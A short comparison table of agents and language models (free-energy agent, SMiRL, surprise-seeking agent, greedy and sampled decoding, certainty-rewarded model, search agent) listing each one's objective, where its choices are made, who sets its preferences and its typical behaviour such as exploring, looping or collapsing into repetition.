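| Agent that minimises expected free energy | Preferred outcomes and information | The agent's planning program | Preferences set by the designer | Explores while there is enough to learn, unless it strongly prefers darkness |
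| SMiRL agent | Low surprise within an episode | The trained agent | None | Stays in a still room, plays skilfully in an unstable game |
| Agent rewarded for surprise | High surprise | The trained agent | None | Explores, but can get stuck at a noisy television |
| Pretrained model, greedy decoding | Low surprisal on human text, in training only | Decoder takes the top token | None | Often loops |
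| Pretrained model, plain sampling | Low surprisal on human text, in training only | Decoder draws at random | None | Rarely loops, drifts towards less predictable text |
| Model rewarded for certainty | Confidence in its own text | Trained network and random draw | None, apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model | Often improves at first, sometimes collapses into repetition or confident errors |
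| Search agent with a penalty for repeated observations | Task reward and new observations | Trained network and decoder | Task set by the developer | Training discourages it from staying with what it has already seen |
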